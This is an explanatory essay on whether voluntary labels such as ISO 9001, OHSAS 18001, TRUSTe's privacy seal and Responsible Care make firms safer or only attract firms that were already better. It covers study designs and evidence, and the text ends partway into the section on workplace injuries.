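# Do Voluntary Quality Labels Improve Safety or Only Signal It? The Evidence, and What It Predicts for AI Trust Marks

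## What a voluntary label is, and how improvement is told from sorting

A voluntary label is a certificate, seal or mark that a firm can earn and display but that the law does not require. ISO 9001 covers how a company manages quality, and OHSAS 18001 covers how it manages workplace safety. Energy Star marks appliances and computers that use little electricity, organic seals mark food grown without most synthetic chemicals, and Cyber Essentials is a British mark for basic computer security. Firms can now also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI systems. Customers, insurers and regulators often take such a label as a sign that the holder is safer or better than its rivals.

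Label holders are often better on average, but that alone doesn't show that the label improved them. Suppose a factory with a safety certificate has fewer injuries than the factory next door. The work of earning the certificate may have made it safer, or it may already have been safe enough to earn the certificate without changing anything. Improvement is the part of the gap that certification caused (economists call this the "treatment effect"), and sorting is the part that existed before certification (the "selection effect").

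Sorting alone is enough for a buyer looking for a careful supplier, because a label that reliably identifies careful suppliers is useful even if none of them changed anything to get it. But a government that pays firms to certify in order to reduce injuries wastes its money unless certification makes the firms safer.

### Who does what in a scheme

Most certificates involve several organisations with separate jobs. One of them writes the standard, which sets out the requirements. For ISO 9001, this is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO does not audit firms or issue certificates, so strictly speaking no company is "certified by ISO". It also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

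An outside organisation called a certification body audits the firm against the standard and issues the certificate if the firm passes. The firm usually pays the certification body. It also pays for consultants and a good deal of staff time, since many companies have to design and document their procedures from scratch.

An accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent, impartial and consistent in their operation, according to the international definition reproduced in *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ISO's *How to become a certification body* says that a national body in the country where the certificate is issued usually does this, and recommends that certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for such certifiers. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, from the certifier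 DNV, says that accreditation audits are typically annual and that a certifier can lose its accreditation.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated manages the agreements under which countries recognise one another's accreditations. It took over the work of two older international bodies on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

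Certification is optional, and ISO states that accreditation, in which an outside body checks the certifier, is not compulsory either. It adds that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. A firm that claims to meet ISO 9001 may therefore have assessed itself, or passed an audit by either an accredited or an unaccredited certifier. A buyer glancing at a logo on a website may not notice which of these the firm has done.

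Organic farming schemes divide the work differently. Large international organisations write the basic standards and accredit smaller national bodies, which certify growers and visit them at least once a year. The economist Allen Blackman describes this arrangement in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future.

For safety, though, the requirements for a certificate matter more than who signs it. Management-system standards such as ISO 9001, OHSAS 18001 and ISO/IEC 42001 require procedures, records and reviews but set no level of performance. Two plants can both hold a certificate for safety management while one has several times the other's injury rate, so long as each has the required procedures and follows them. The ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, is based on the premise that well-defined, documented procedures make output more consistent,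 so a firm with consistently mediocre output could qualify.

A performance threshold is a measured level that a product must meet to carry a label. For example, a refrigerator earns the Energy Star label only if tests show that it uses little enough electricity. Organic rules instead specify practices, such as avoiding synthetic pesticides, without measuring the effects on soil or streams. With a self-declared seal, the firm makes the claim itself and no outsider audits it. The seal can still be truthful, and a firm that lies on one may face legal trouble, but the buyer has only the firm's word.

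### Why buyers want labels and why firms seek them

Labels exist because buyers often cannot see quality before they pay. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can stop trade completely. Suppose that used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car should then sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so there is a single price, p, and only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Raising p brings in better cars, but their average value to buyers stays below p, so nothing sells. Akerlof's remedies included guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certificates.

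In that argument, a certificate that separated good cars from bad would rescue the market even if no seller improved. But Akerlof also pointed out that quality falls when buyers judge by the average, because the reward for a good product goes to the whole group of sellers and hardly any of it to the one who made it. A credible label returns that reward to the individual seller, who then has a reason to improve. Blackman describes the same process in farming. Labels let consumers find green goods, the extra demand raises their price, and the higher price gives dirtier producers a reason to clean up so that they can qualify. This fails if the standard is too lax to exclude dirty producers, or if the premium doesn't cover the cost of compliance and paperwork. Even when the standard is strict enough and the premium high enough, producers who already meet the standard have the strongest reason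 to join, since they collect the premium without changing anything.

Researchers give three accounts of why firms certify, and each predicts something different.

On the signalling account, a firm certifies so that customers will recognise quality it already has. Buyers cannot see that quality, but they can infer it from a signal, which is something costly that good firms can afford more easily than bad ones. Sales should therefore rise after certification, but costs and defects need not change.

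On the efficiency account, the work of meeting the standard should itself lower a firm's costs. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, describe how this could happen. A firm that has to measure quality constantly and correct defects whenever they occur should have fewer defects and catch the rest sooner, when they are cheaper to fix. Documenting a procedure can reveal that it is obsolete, and new employees can learn from the written procedure instead of relying on one veteran's memory.

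Under the remaining account, institutional theory, firms certify because customers insist or because their peers have done it. A company with this motive may do the minimum needed to pass. The pressure can be strong enough that certification is hardly voluntary, since ISO notes that it is a contractual requirement in some industries. Governments also offer incentives. Denmark has exempted workplaces with certified safety management from regular screening inspections, according to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency.

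*Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* tests the three accounts against each other. It uses data from 1997 to 2002 on Indian software exporters, some of which were certified under the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well an organisation manages software development. Firms that were already more cost-effective, and firms that sold more abroad, were more likely to certify. After certification, their exports grew significantly but their cost structure did not improve. This fits signalling best, although exports might also have grown because the software got better in ways that did not show up in the cost figures. By contrast, Corbett and colleagues found that production costs fell relative to sales at American manufacturers with ISO 9000 certificates. Both findings may be right, since the industries, countries and certificates differ, and firms are unlikely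 to all have the same motive for certifying.

### The gap and its two parts

The gap that a researcher sees between certified and uncertified firms is the sum of the two parts:

observed gap = sorting + improvement

An invented example shows how to tell improvement from sorting. One group of plants earns a safety certificate, a group of similar plants never does, and researchers count injuries per 100 workers in each.

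| Injuries per 100 workers | Certified plants | Comparison plants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Just before certification | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| After certification | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

In the last row, certified plants had 1.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers than comparison plants. A gap of 1.0 existed before any plant had a certificate, and that part is sorting. The rest is improvement. The certified plants cut their rate by 0.8 (from 5.0 to 4.2). The comparison plants cut theirs by 0.2 without a certificate (from 6.0 to 5.8), so the certified plants would presumably have managed about 0.2 without one too. Subtracting that from 0.8 leaves an improvement of 0.6, which accounts for the rest of the 1.6 gap.

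In symbols, write C for the injury rate in certified plants and U for the rate in uncertified ones, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

U₁ − C₁ = (U₀ − C₀) + [(C₀ − C₁) − (U₀ − U₁)]

After the equals sign, the term in round brackets represents sorting and the term in square brackets represents improvement. The identity is always true as arithmetic, but whether the term in square brackets really measures improvement depends heavily on the date the researcher picks for "before".

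To pass the audit, a plant has to put guards on machines, train people and start keeping records beforehand, so some of the improvement comes before certification. If the baseline is the top row of the table, two years earlier, the rates are 5.6 for the certified plants and 6.1 for the comparison plants, so sorting is only 0.5. The certified plants have since cut their rate by 1.4 and the comparison plants by 0.3, which makes improvement 1.1. That is nearly double the previous figure, although the plants and the final gap are the same, because the earlier baseline captures improvement that firms make while getting ready for the audit. This is the preparation effect, which a study can mistake for sorting.

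Corbett and colleagues designed their study around this problem. Implementing ISO 9000 typically takes 6 to 18 months, so they set the baseline two years before certification. They then tracked return on assets (operating income as a share of a firm's assets) for 554 certified manufacturers and for uncertified controls. In their main comparison, the certified firms had gained an average of 2.1 percentage points on the controls by the year of certification. The estimated gain in the following year was −0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. If the researchers had set the baseline at certification, they would have seen almost no effect in that first year and might well have attributed the whole advantage to sorting.

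An early baseline can credit the certificate with improvements it did not cause. Suppose a new manager arrived at one of the invented plants two years ago, cut injuries for reasons unrelated to any standard, and later applied for the certificate because it had become easy to get. Nobody can tell from the injury rates alone what caused the disputed reduction of 0.5 injuries per 100 workers. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar ambiguity. The Danish workplaces that certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years beforehand, and the researchers could not tell whether that was sorting or preparation.

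A label can also attract worse firms than average, which is called adverse selection. The first term is then negative, and the raw gap understates the label's effect. For example, if labeled plants start at 6.4 injuries against 6.0 elsewhere and end at 5.4 against 5.8, the final gap is only 0.4, but the labeled plants improved by 0.8 more than the others.

Even with better data, splitting the gap into improvement and sorting has a limit, because the two may not be independent. Corbett and colleagues suggest that some firms have something like a "gene for good management" that stays dormant until ISO 9000 switches it on. If so, certification does cause improvement, but only in the kind of firms that apply. Requiring every firm to certify could therefore produce less improvement than the voluntary results suggest.

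### How researchers separate the two

The weakest design compares firms at a single date. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces once and compared the safety efforts of those with and without certified safety management. Such a survey can show that the two groups differ. Without data from before certification, it cannot show how much of the difference comes from sorting and how much from improvement, however many workplaces answer.

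#### Matched comparison

A matched comparison compares certified firms with uncertified ones that looked similar before certification. Blackman, in Resources, describes how this was done for coffee growers in Costa Rica and Colombia. For each certified organic grower, the researchers searched their sample for an uncertified grower with very similar education, farm size, coffee variety and other traits that affect environmental performance. They then compared the average practices of the two groups. Without matching, the comparison would not have worked in Cauca, the Colombian region, where well over half the growers met most organic standards before organic certification existed there.

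Matching can account only for measured differences, so it misses unmeasured ones such as a farmer's private dislike of pesticides or a plant manager's conscientiousness. The choice of traits to match on can also change the estimate a lot. Corbett and colleagues used six different control groups, matching on industry plus size, profitability or both, and using either the single closest firm or the average of all close firms. Five years after the baseline, the average gain in return on assets was 2.3 percentage points with one control group and 9.0 with another. All six estimates were positive and statistically significant, which is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but the largest was about four times the smallest.

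Part of that range comes from regression to the mean. Certified firms were more profitable than average to begin with, so a researcher looking for an uncertified firm with the same profit may choose an ordinary firm that had an unusually good year. When that firm's profit returns to normal the next year, the certified firm appears to pull ahead. Corbett and colleagues checked for this by looking at the year before the baseline. When they matched firms on profitability alone, the uncertified controls had gained on the certified firms during that year, as one would expect if luck had raised their profits. Matching on size as well removed this pattern and cut the estimated effect by about half.

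Firm closures can also bias comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those adopting ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than their matched controls. Any later comparison of wages or injuries therefore compares adopters with only the controls that survived. Because the weakest controls have dropped out, the label probably looks less useful than it was.

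#### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in certified firms with the change in similar uncertified firms over the same years. In the invented example, this was 0.8 less 0.2, or 0.6. Its strength is that it cancels out any fixed difference between the groups, even one that nobody measured. If a plant has always been more careful than its neighbour, for example, that difference exists both before and after certification, so the subtraction removes it.

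The design assumes that, without the certificate, both groups would have changed in the same way, so it can't remove the effect of anything else that changes for only one group. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together earlier on, but that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. Corbett and colleagues describe a way this could have affected their own result. American firms that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek ISO 9000. If European customers had increased their buying faster than others did in the 1990s, those exporters would have prospered even without the certificate. The researchers knew of no sign that this had happened, but their method could not rule out every such explanation.

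The gap between certified and uncertified firms can also widen because the uncertified firms get worse. In the same study, many certified firms barely raised their profitability above its starting level, while the uncertified firms' profitability fell. The difference between the two changes would be the same if the certified firms had made large gains and the uncertified firms had stayed level.

The two designs work best together. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) combines them to assess a scheme that Ontario's workplace insurer launched shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers matched 1,680 participating firms with similar non-participants and followed them for 48 months. The pandemic affected hospitals and factories very differently, so comparing the two groups might not remove its effect. The researchers therefore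 counted lost-time injuries both with and without COVID-19 claims, and reductions were clearer when those claims were excluded. Firms that enrolled later had an 11% lower rate than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%). Healthcare, construction and smaller firms showed no apparent reduction.

The same evaluation shows how sorting can re-enter a comparison. Firms that had progressed through the programme had a 9% lower rate, but firms progress by persisting, and those that persist with a safety programme through a pandemic are probably unusual in other ways too.

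#### Random assignment

If researchers could assign certification at random, certified and uncertified firms would differ beforehand only by chance, in unmeasured traits as well as measured ones. They can't do that with a voluntary label, but they can randomise an offer, such as a free audit or help with the paperwork. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 40% of plants with the offer certify, against 10% of those without it, and that plants with the offer average 0.18 fewer injuries per 100 workers. The offer changed the decision of 30% of plants, so certification prevented an average of 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.6, injuries per 100 workers at those plants.

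The calculation assumes that the offer affects safety only through certification. If the free consultant also fixes a dangerous press in plants that never apply, the estimate is too high. The estimate also applies only to plants that certified because of the offer. Certification may have a quite different effect on plants that would have certified anyway or would not have certified even with the offer.

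#### Just above and just below a cut-off

Where a scheme awards its label by score, researchers can compare applicants that barely passed with applicants that barely failed. If the pass mark is 70, plants that scored 71 are likely to be much like plants that scored 69, so a jump in later safety between the two groups probably comes from the label. Because both groups applied and prepared, the comparison isn't distorted by differences between plants that apply and plants that don't, but it also misses any improvement made while preparing. A label could therefore lead to large improvements among all applicants without producing a jump in safety at the pass mark.

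The design fails if applicants can influence their scores, or if a friendly auditor rounds 69 up to 70, because the plants just above the pass mark are then the ones that could influence the result. Its findings also apply only to firms near the pass mark. And it needs scores and a record of who failed, which audits of management systems seldom provide, because an auditor who finds a fault generally lets the firm correct it and then issues the certificate.

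Few studies have used good designs. Blackman and a colleague reviewed the evidence on sustainability labels for bananas, coffee, fish, timber and tourism and found 46 relevant studies, of which only 11 used methods likely to give unbiased results. Two of the 11 looked at environmental effects, and neither found a significant benefit.

### When firms report their own results

Any of these designs can fail if the firm itself reports the outcome. Injury counts are the clearest case, because a safety-management standard requires better record-keeping, so certified firms record a larger share of their injuries. Suppose that all the plants in the invented example used to record 80% of their injuries. The certified plants then start recording 95%, while their true injury rate falls from 5.0 to 4.2. Their recorded rate barely changes, from 4.0 to 3.99. The comparison plants still record 80%, and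 their recorded rate falls from 4.8 to 4.64. On paper the certified plants have improved slightly less than the others, even though their true rate fell by 0.6 more.

The error can also favour the label, because a plant that needs a low injury count to keep a customer has a reason to leave minor injuries out of the log. Severe accidents are harder to hide, which is one reason Dyreborg and colleagues focused on them and took their data from a national insurance register instead of asking the workplaces.

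Opinions are even weaker evidence. Managers who have spent a year and a sizeable budget on a certificate are not neutral judges of whether it was worth it, and most of the early research on ISO 9000 relied on asking them. Corbett and colleagues cite two studies from the Basque Country that show how much managers' answers can differ from financial results. In the first, a survey, companies reported substantial operational and financial benefits from ISO 9000. The second, which shared two researchers with the survey, tracked sales and profits and found that more profitable firms were more likely to certify, but that certification did not make them more profitable.

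## Which firms apply: privacy seals, Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Whether a label picks out good firms depends on which firms find it worth earning. The economist Michael Spence explained the condition in 1973 using college degrees. Even if college taught nothing useful, employers could use degrees to identify productive people, as long as those people could earn one more easily and the extra pay made it worth earning for them but not for everyone else. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) extend this to certificates in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*. A label separates good firms from bad ones when its benefit is greater than a good firm's cost of earning it and less than a bad firm's.

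Suppose a label brings its holder 50 in extra sales. A good firm can pass the audit for 20, but a bad firm would first have to spend 80 fixing its problems. The good firm would gain 30 by applying and the bad firm would lose 30, so only the good firm applies.

Now suppose the audit becomes lax, and a bad firm can pass by spending 30 to write the required policies, which it then ignores. It gains 20 by applying, so both firms hold the label and buyers can't use it to tell them apart.

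The benefit of a seal, like its cost, may differ between firms. An honest shop with a familiar name gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, but a dubious, unknown shop may gain a lot. If the seal costs 20 and is worth 15 to the honest shop and 40 to the dubious one, only the dubious shop applies. This is adverse selection, and a buyer who sees the seal should then trust the shop less.

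| Case | Good firm | Bad firm | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audit | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 80 = −30 | Good firm only |
| Lax audit | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 30 = 20 | Both |
| Lax audit, bad firm gains more | 15 − 20 = −5 | 40 − 20 = 20 | Bad firm only |

### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe, an American organisation, certified websites' privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. It seems to have ended up close to the last row. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal.

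Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited on the web. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that later arrived at each address. It installed every download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, security exploits and links to bad sites.

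| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. But TRUSTe's members also tended to run complex sites, which have more ways to mistreat users. A page with no forms or downloads can hardly send junk mail or install spyware. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. With traffic and type of site held constant, the negative link between the seal and trustworthiness weakened by about a third (the coefficient went from −0.276 to −0.187) but remained statistically significant. Complexity probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

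Edelman's results also call for caution because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send registrants hundreds of emails a week and still comply with those rules. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, so it is fair to test it as one. That seems right for judging what shoppers could infer from the seal, but the results don't show whether TRUSTe applied its own rules properly.

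Edelman circulated the findings before publishing them, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected them in a blog post that September. It wrote that 12% of applicants, on average, failed to earn certification, and that every successful site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Edelman had named four members as bad actors. TRUSTe wrote that two had left the programme, a third had never held a seal but was on the member list because of a database error, and the fourth made tracking software that it would have to submit to a new certification programme.

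Even if all of this is accurate, it is compatible with Edelman's result. A scheme can reject one applicant in eight, make the rest revise their privacy policies, and still have members that are worse than the average site if enough bad sites apply. The database error is a fair objection to the data, but about 27 of the 50 untrustworthy members would have to be misclassified to bring TRUSTe's rate down to the 2.5% of other sites.

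BBBOnline, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, cost up to $7,000 a year, about as much as TRUSTe's. A fee costs good and bad firms the same, so it can't separate them. The two seals differed in how closely they checked firms. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It reported revoking only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. A dubious site would have found it much harder to qualify for BBBOnline, which required applicants to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on privacy.

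The evidence that BBBOnline attracted better sites is thin, though. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy. SiteAdvisor found three, but the difference is not statistically significant. Checking applicants properly was also slow, and BBBOnline built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. The bureau's less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

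Edelman compared sites at one date, so the study could not show how the seal affected the sites that held it. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, tried to measure that effect. From the 10,000 most visited sites, Listokin matched TRUSTe's members with uncertified sites of similar traffic and industry and compared how each group changed between 2007 and 2015. Sites that adopted the seal in those years became almost 5% less likely than their matches to earn a good score from TrustGauge, an index of websites' trustworthiness. They also became more likely to have had a data breach.

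These results are fragile. The fall in TrustGauge scores did not appear among the 58 sites that held the seal in both years. TrustGauge scores and breach records also barely correlated with each other or with other measures of privacy, so it isn't clear that either measures privacy. Before any matching, TRUSTe's members scored better than other sites, the opposite of what Edelman found. But TrustGauge gives busy sites higher scores by design, and TRUSTe's members were busy. The study found no sign that the seal improved anyone's privacy, but it is weak evidence that the seal made privacy worse.

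The case that TRUSTe's checks were lax grew stronger in 2014, when the FTC charged that the company had failed to carry out promised recertifications in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

### Why buyers went on trusting the seal

Hundreds of sites renewed TRUSTe's seal year after year, even though a worthless signal can't last in Spence's model. In the model, buyers notice that the label means nothing and stop paying extra for it, and then firms stop applying.

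Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that held it in earlier years, and that others never learn. A scheme can then start with reputable members and earn a good name, which worse sites later exploit. TRUSTe's membership lists are consistent with this. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. This is lower than the 5.4% figure because it covers the whole list, including less popular sites. However, Edelman had only recent test results and assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when tested. Bad sites that had closed in the meantime would make the early lists look cleaner than they were.

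Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, tested what happens when buyers hear bad news about a seal. They showed 757 Americans a website for an invented cloud storage service, with an invented seal on it. Everyone except a control group then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the organisation behind it as credible or not.

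Only readers of the wholly favourable article trusted the seal noticeably more than the others. A single bad report about either the seal or its issuer was enough to raise doubts. People who doubted the seal felt less protected by the storage service, and people who mistrusted the issuer were more likely to mistrust the service. Part of the effect came from a suspicion that the service was using the seal to manipulate them. A discredited seal can therefore do a firm more harm than having no seal. But Lins and colleagues produced this effect by giving people an article to read, and few shoppers at the checkout look up who issued a logo.

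### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's scheme had even weaker checks. After the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, polls found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt. Firms could choose whether to join the association, and members could point to the code as a sign that they took care, though it was not a separate certificate.

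The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each year members assessed their own progress in a report that the chief executive signed. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, expected such a code to attract dirty firms. Those firms were more likely to face lawsuits, activists and inspections, and after an accident they could use their membership to argue that they had followed accepted practice. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where the bad firm has more to gain.

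King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same narrow industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were indeed more likely to be members in 1990. Larger firms, better-known firms and those in dirtier branches of the industry were also more likely to be members.

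Members also improved more slowly afterwards. They fell behind non-members by about 0.045 a year on a measure of relative emissions whose standard deviation across firms was 0.8. In a separate calculation using total emissions, the annual rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members.

When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on little data, because only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could contribute to the estimate, and few did. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the code had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up. They also point out that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

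Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, went further in removing the effect of sorting. They looked for things that, like a randomised offer, pushed a firm to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. Their main candidates were the characteristics of the firm's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey forces a company to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaner practices do not spread from one plant to the other.

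A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to about four years of average cuts.

The size of the increase is uncertain, however. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Their main estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Both versions support the conclusion that the code brought no sizeable cut in pollution, which is safer than concluding that it caused a 16% rise.

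Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found the opposite for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants. Their slides on this research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe a reportable accident as one that causes at least one death or three hospitalisations, which is hard to leave out of the record.

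The same code may have reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents are expensive for the firm, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. King and Lenox had suggested that such a code can spread good practice when the practice is also profitable for the firm. Even the smaller accident estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

#### What outside checks changed

The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members had to renew the certificate every three years. By then the code required little that was new, since laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

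Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared the plants of Responsible Care members with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010 in a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. After outside checks began, members' emissions fell relative to those of non-members. But they remained higher throughout, and their rate of decline did not change relative to that of non-members.

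These findings are hard to reconcile, but a single drop around 2005 would explain them. So would the draft's use of absolute emissions, because if two groups both cut by 5% a year, the dirtier group cuts more pounds. The result does not prove that auditors fixed the scheme, particularly since they checked whether members had a management system, not how much they emitted.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 had outside auditors from the start. As an environmental management-system standard, it requires objectives, training, written procedures and internal audits but sets no limit on pollution. Some members of the committee that developed it told the US Congress that the certificate would distinguish companies committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum.

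King, Lenox and Terlaak checked this with the same kind of emissions data, for 7,899 American factories between 1995 and 2001. About 7% of the factories were eventually certified, and these were 0.18 standard deviations dirtier than similar plants in their industry. Plants were also more likely to certify if their customers were far away or abroad, or if they supplied carmakers. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favour certified suppliers.

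The certificate did carry some information, because certified plants were more likely to have a working environmental management system. King and colleagues inferred that a plant had such a system when it reported cutting waste after internal audits, staff suggestions or similar practices. Plants with a system went on to improve more than plants without one, and many had set theirs up before ISO 14001 existed. A buyer therefore had reason to take the certificate as a sign that a plant had a system for getting cleaner, but would have been wrong to take it as a sign that the plant was already clean.

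Certification itself brought no significant further improvement, but this is only limited evidence that it had no effect. The estimated effect of the certificate was 0.06, close to the 0.08 for having a system, but it was less precise and did not meet the 1% significance threshold that King and colleagues chose because their sample was so large. They warn that most plants had not been certified for long enough to tell whether certification helped. Also, if a plant installs a system to earn the certificate, this method credits the improvement to the system, even though the certificate prompted it.

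Other research found a larger benefit. In their literature review, Vidovic and colleagues single out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic comparisons of certified and uncertified facilities over time. Using different methods, both studies found that certified facilities cut their emissions more. King and colleagues think their result is consistent with that of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate having a management system from certifying it. If so, it is still unclear how many of those plants would have installed the system anyway.

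### What separated the schemes that drew good firms

To draw good firms, a label needs a check that is harder to pass for firms that are bad in the way buyers care about. Outside auditing alone doesn't ensure this. ISO 14001 required outside audits but still attracted dirtier plants, because the auditors examined procedures, and a dirty plant can write procedures about as easily as a clean one. BBBOnline came closest, because a dishonest shop has difficulty keeping a satisfactory complaints record. TRUSTe and the early Responsible Care asked firms to describe themselves, which is easy for a bad firm to do. Certifiers also have little reason to make the check harder, since the firms they certify usually pay them.

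The kind of standard doesn't determine which firms apply either. OHSAS 18001 is a management-system standard like ISO 14001, yet the Danish workplaces that adopted it were already safer than others two years beforehand. The other half of Spence's condition, who stands to gain, may matter as much. Responsible Care offered the most to firms that feared lawsuits and regulators, and a privacy seal offers the most to sites that nobody has reason to trust.

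King and colleagues conclude that the more a standard's practices help the firms that adopt them, the more reason weak firms have to join, and the less the certificate can identify strong firms. A scheme that identifies strong firms well may therefore do little to improve its members, while a scheme full of poor performers may be working if they improve after joining. Responsible Care's accident figures suggest that members can improve in this way, but its pollution figures show that improvement is not guaranteed.

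## Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries

Injury rates are the most direct test of a workplace safety label, because the label is meant to prevent injuries. The main label used to be OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution published in 1999. ISO published its successor, ISO 45001, in 2018. Certified firms had three years to switch before OHSAS 18001 officially ended in 2021, according to OSHwiki. By 2021 more than 370,000 workplaces held the new certificate, based on ISO survey data cited in *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023).

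Both standards require a firm to have a safety policy, objectives, a way of finding hazards and judging how serious they are, clear responsibilities, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Neither standard sets an injury target. ISO 45001 "does not state specific criteria for OH&S [occupational health and safety] performance" (ISO, 2018). The firm chooses its own objectives and is supposed to keep improving from wherever it starts.

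Documents prevent injuries only if they change what happens in the workplace. Madsen and colleagues describe how this is meant to work. Auditors help the firm find which of its procedures fall short of the standard. The firm fixes them, for example by assessing risks systematically and involving managers and workers. The risk assessments then lead to physical changes that prevent injuries, such as fall protection or quieter machines. Any of these steps can fail, but most researchers have compared only certification and injury counts, without examining the steps in between.

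### The United States, Denmark, Spain and Korea

The best evidence on OHSAS 18001 comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked lists of certified workplaces from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 American certifications, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, a podcast episode about the research.

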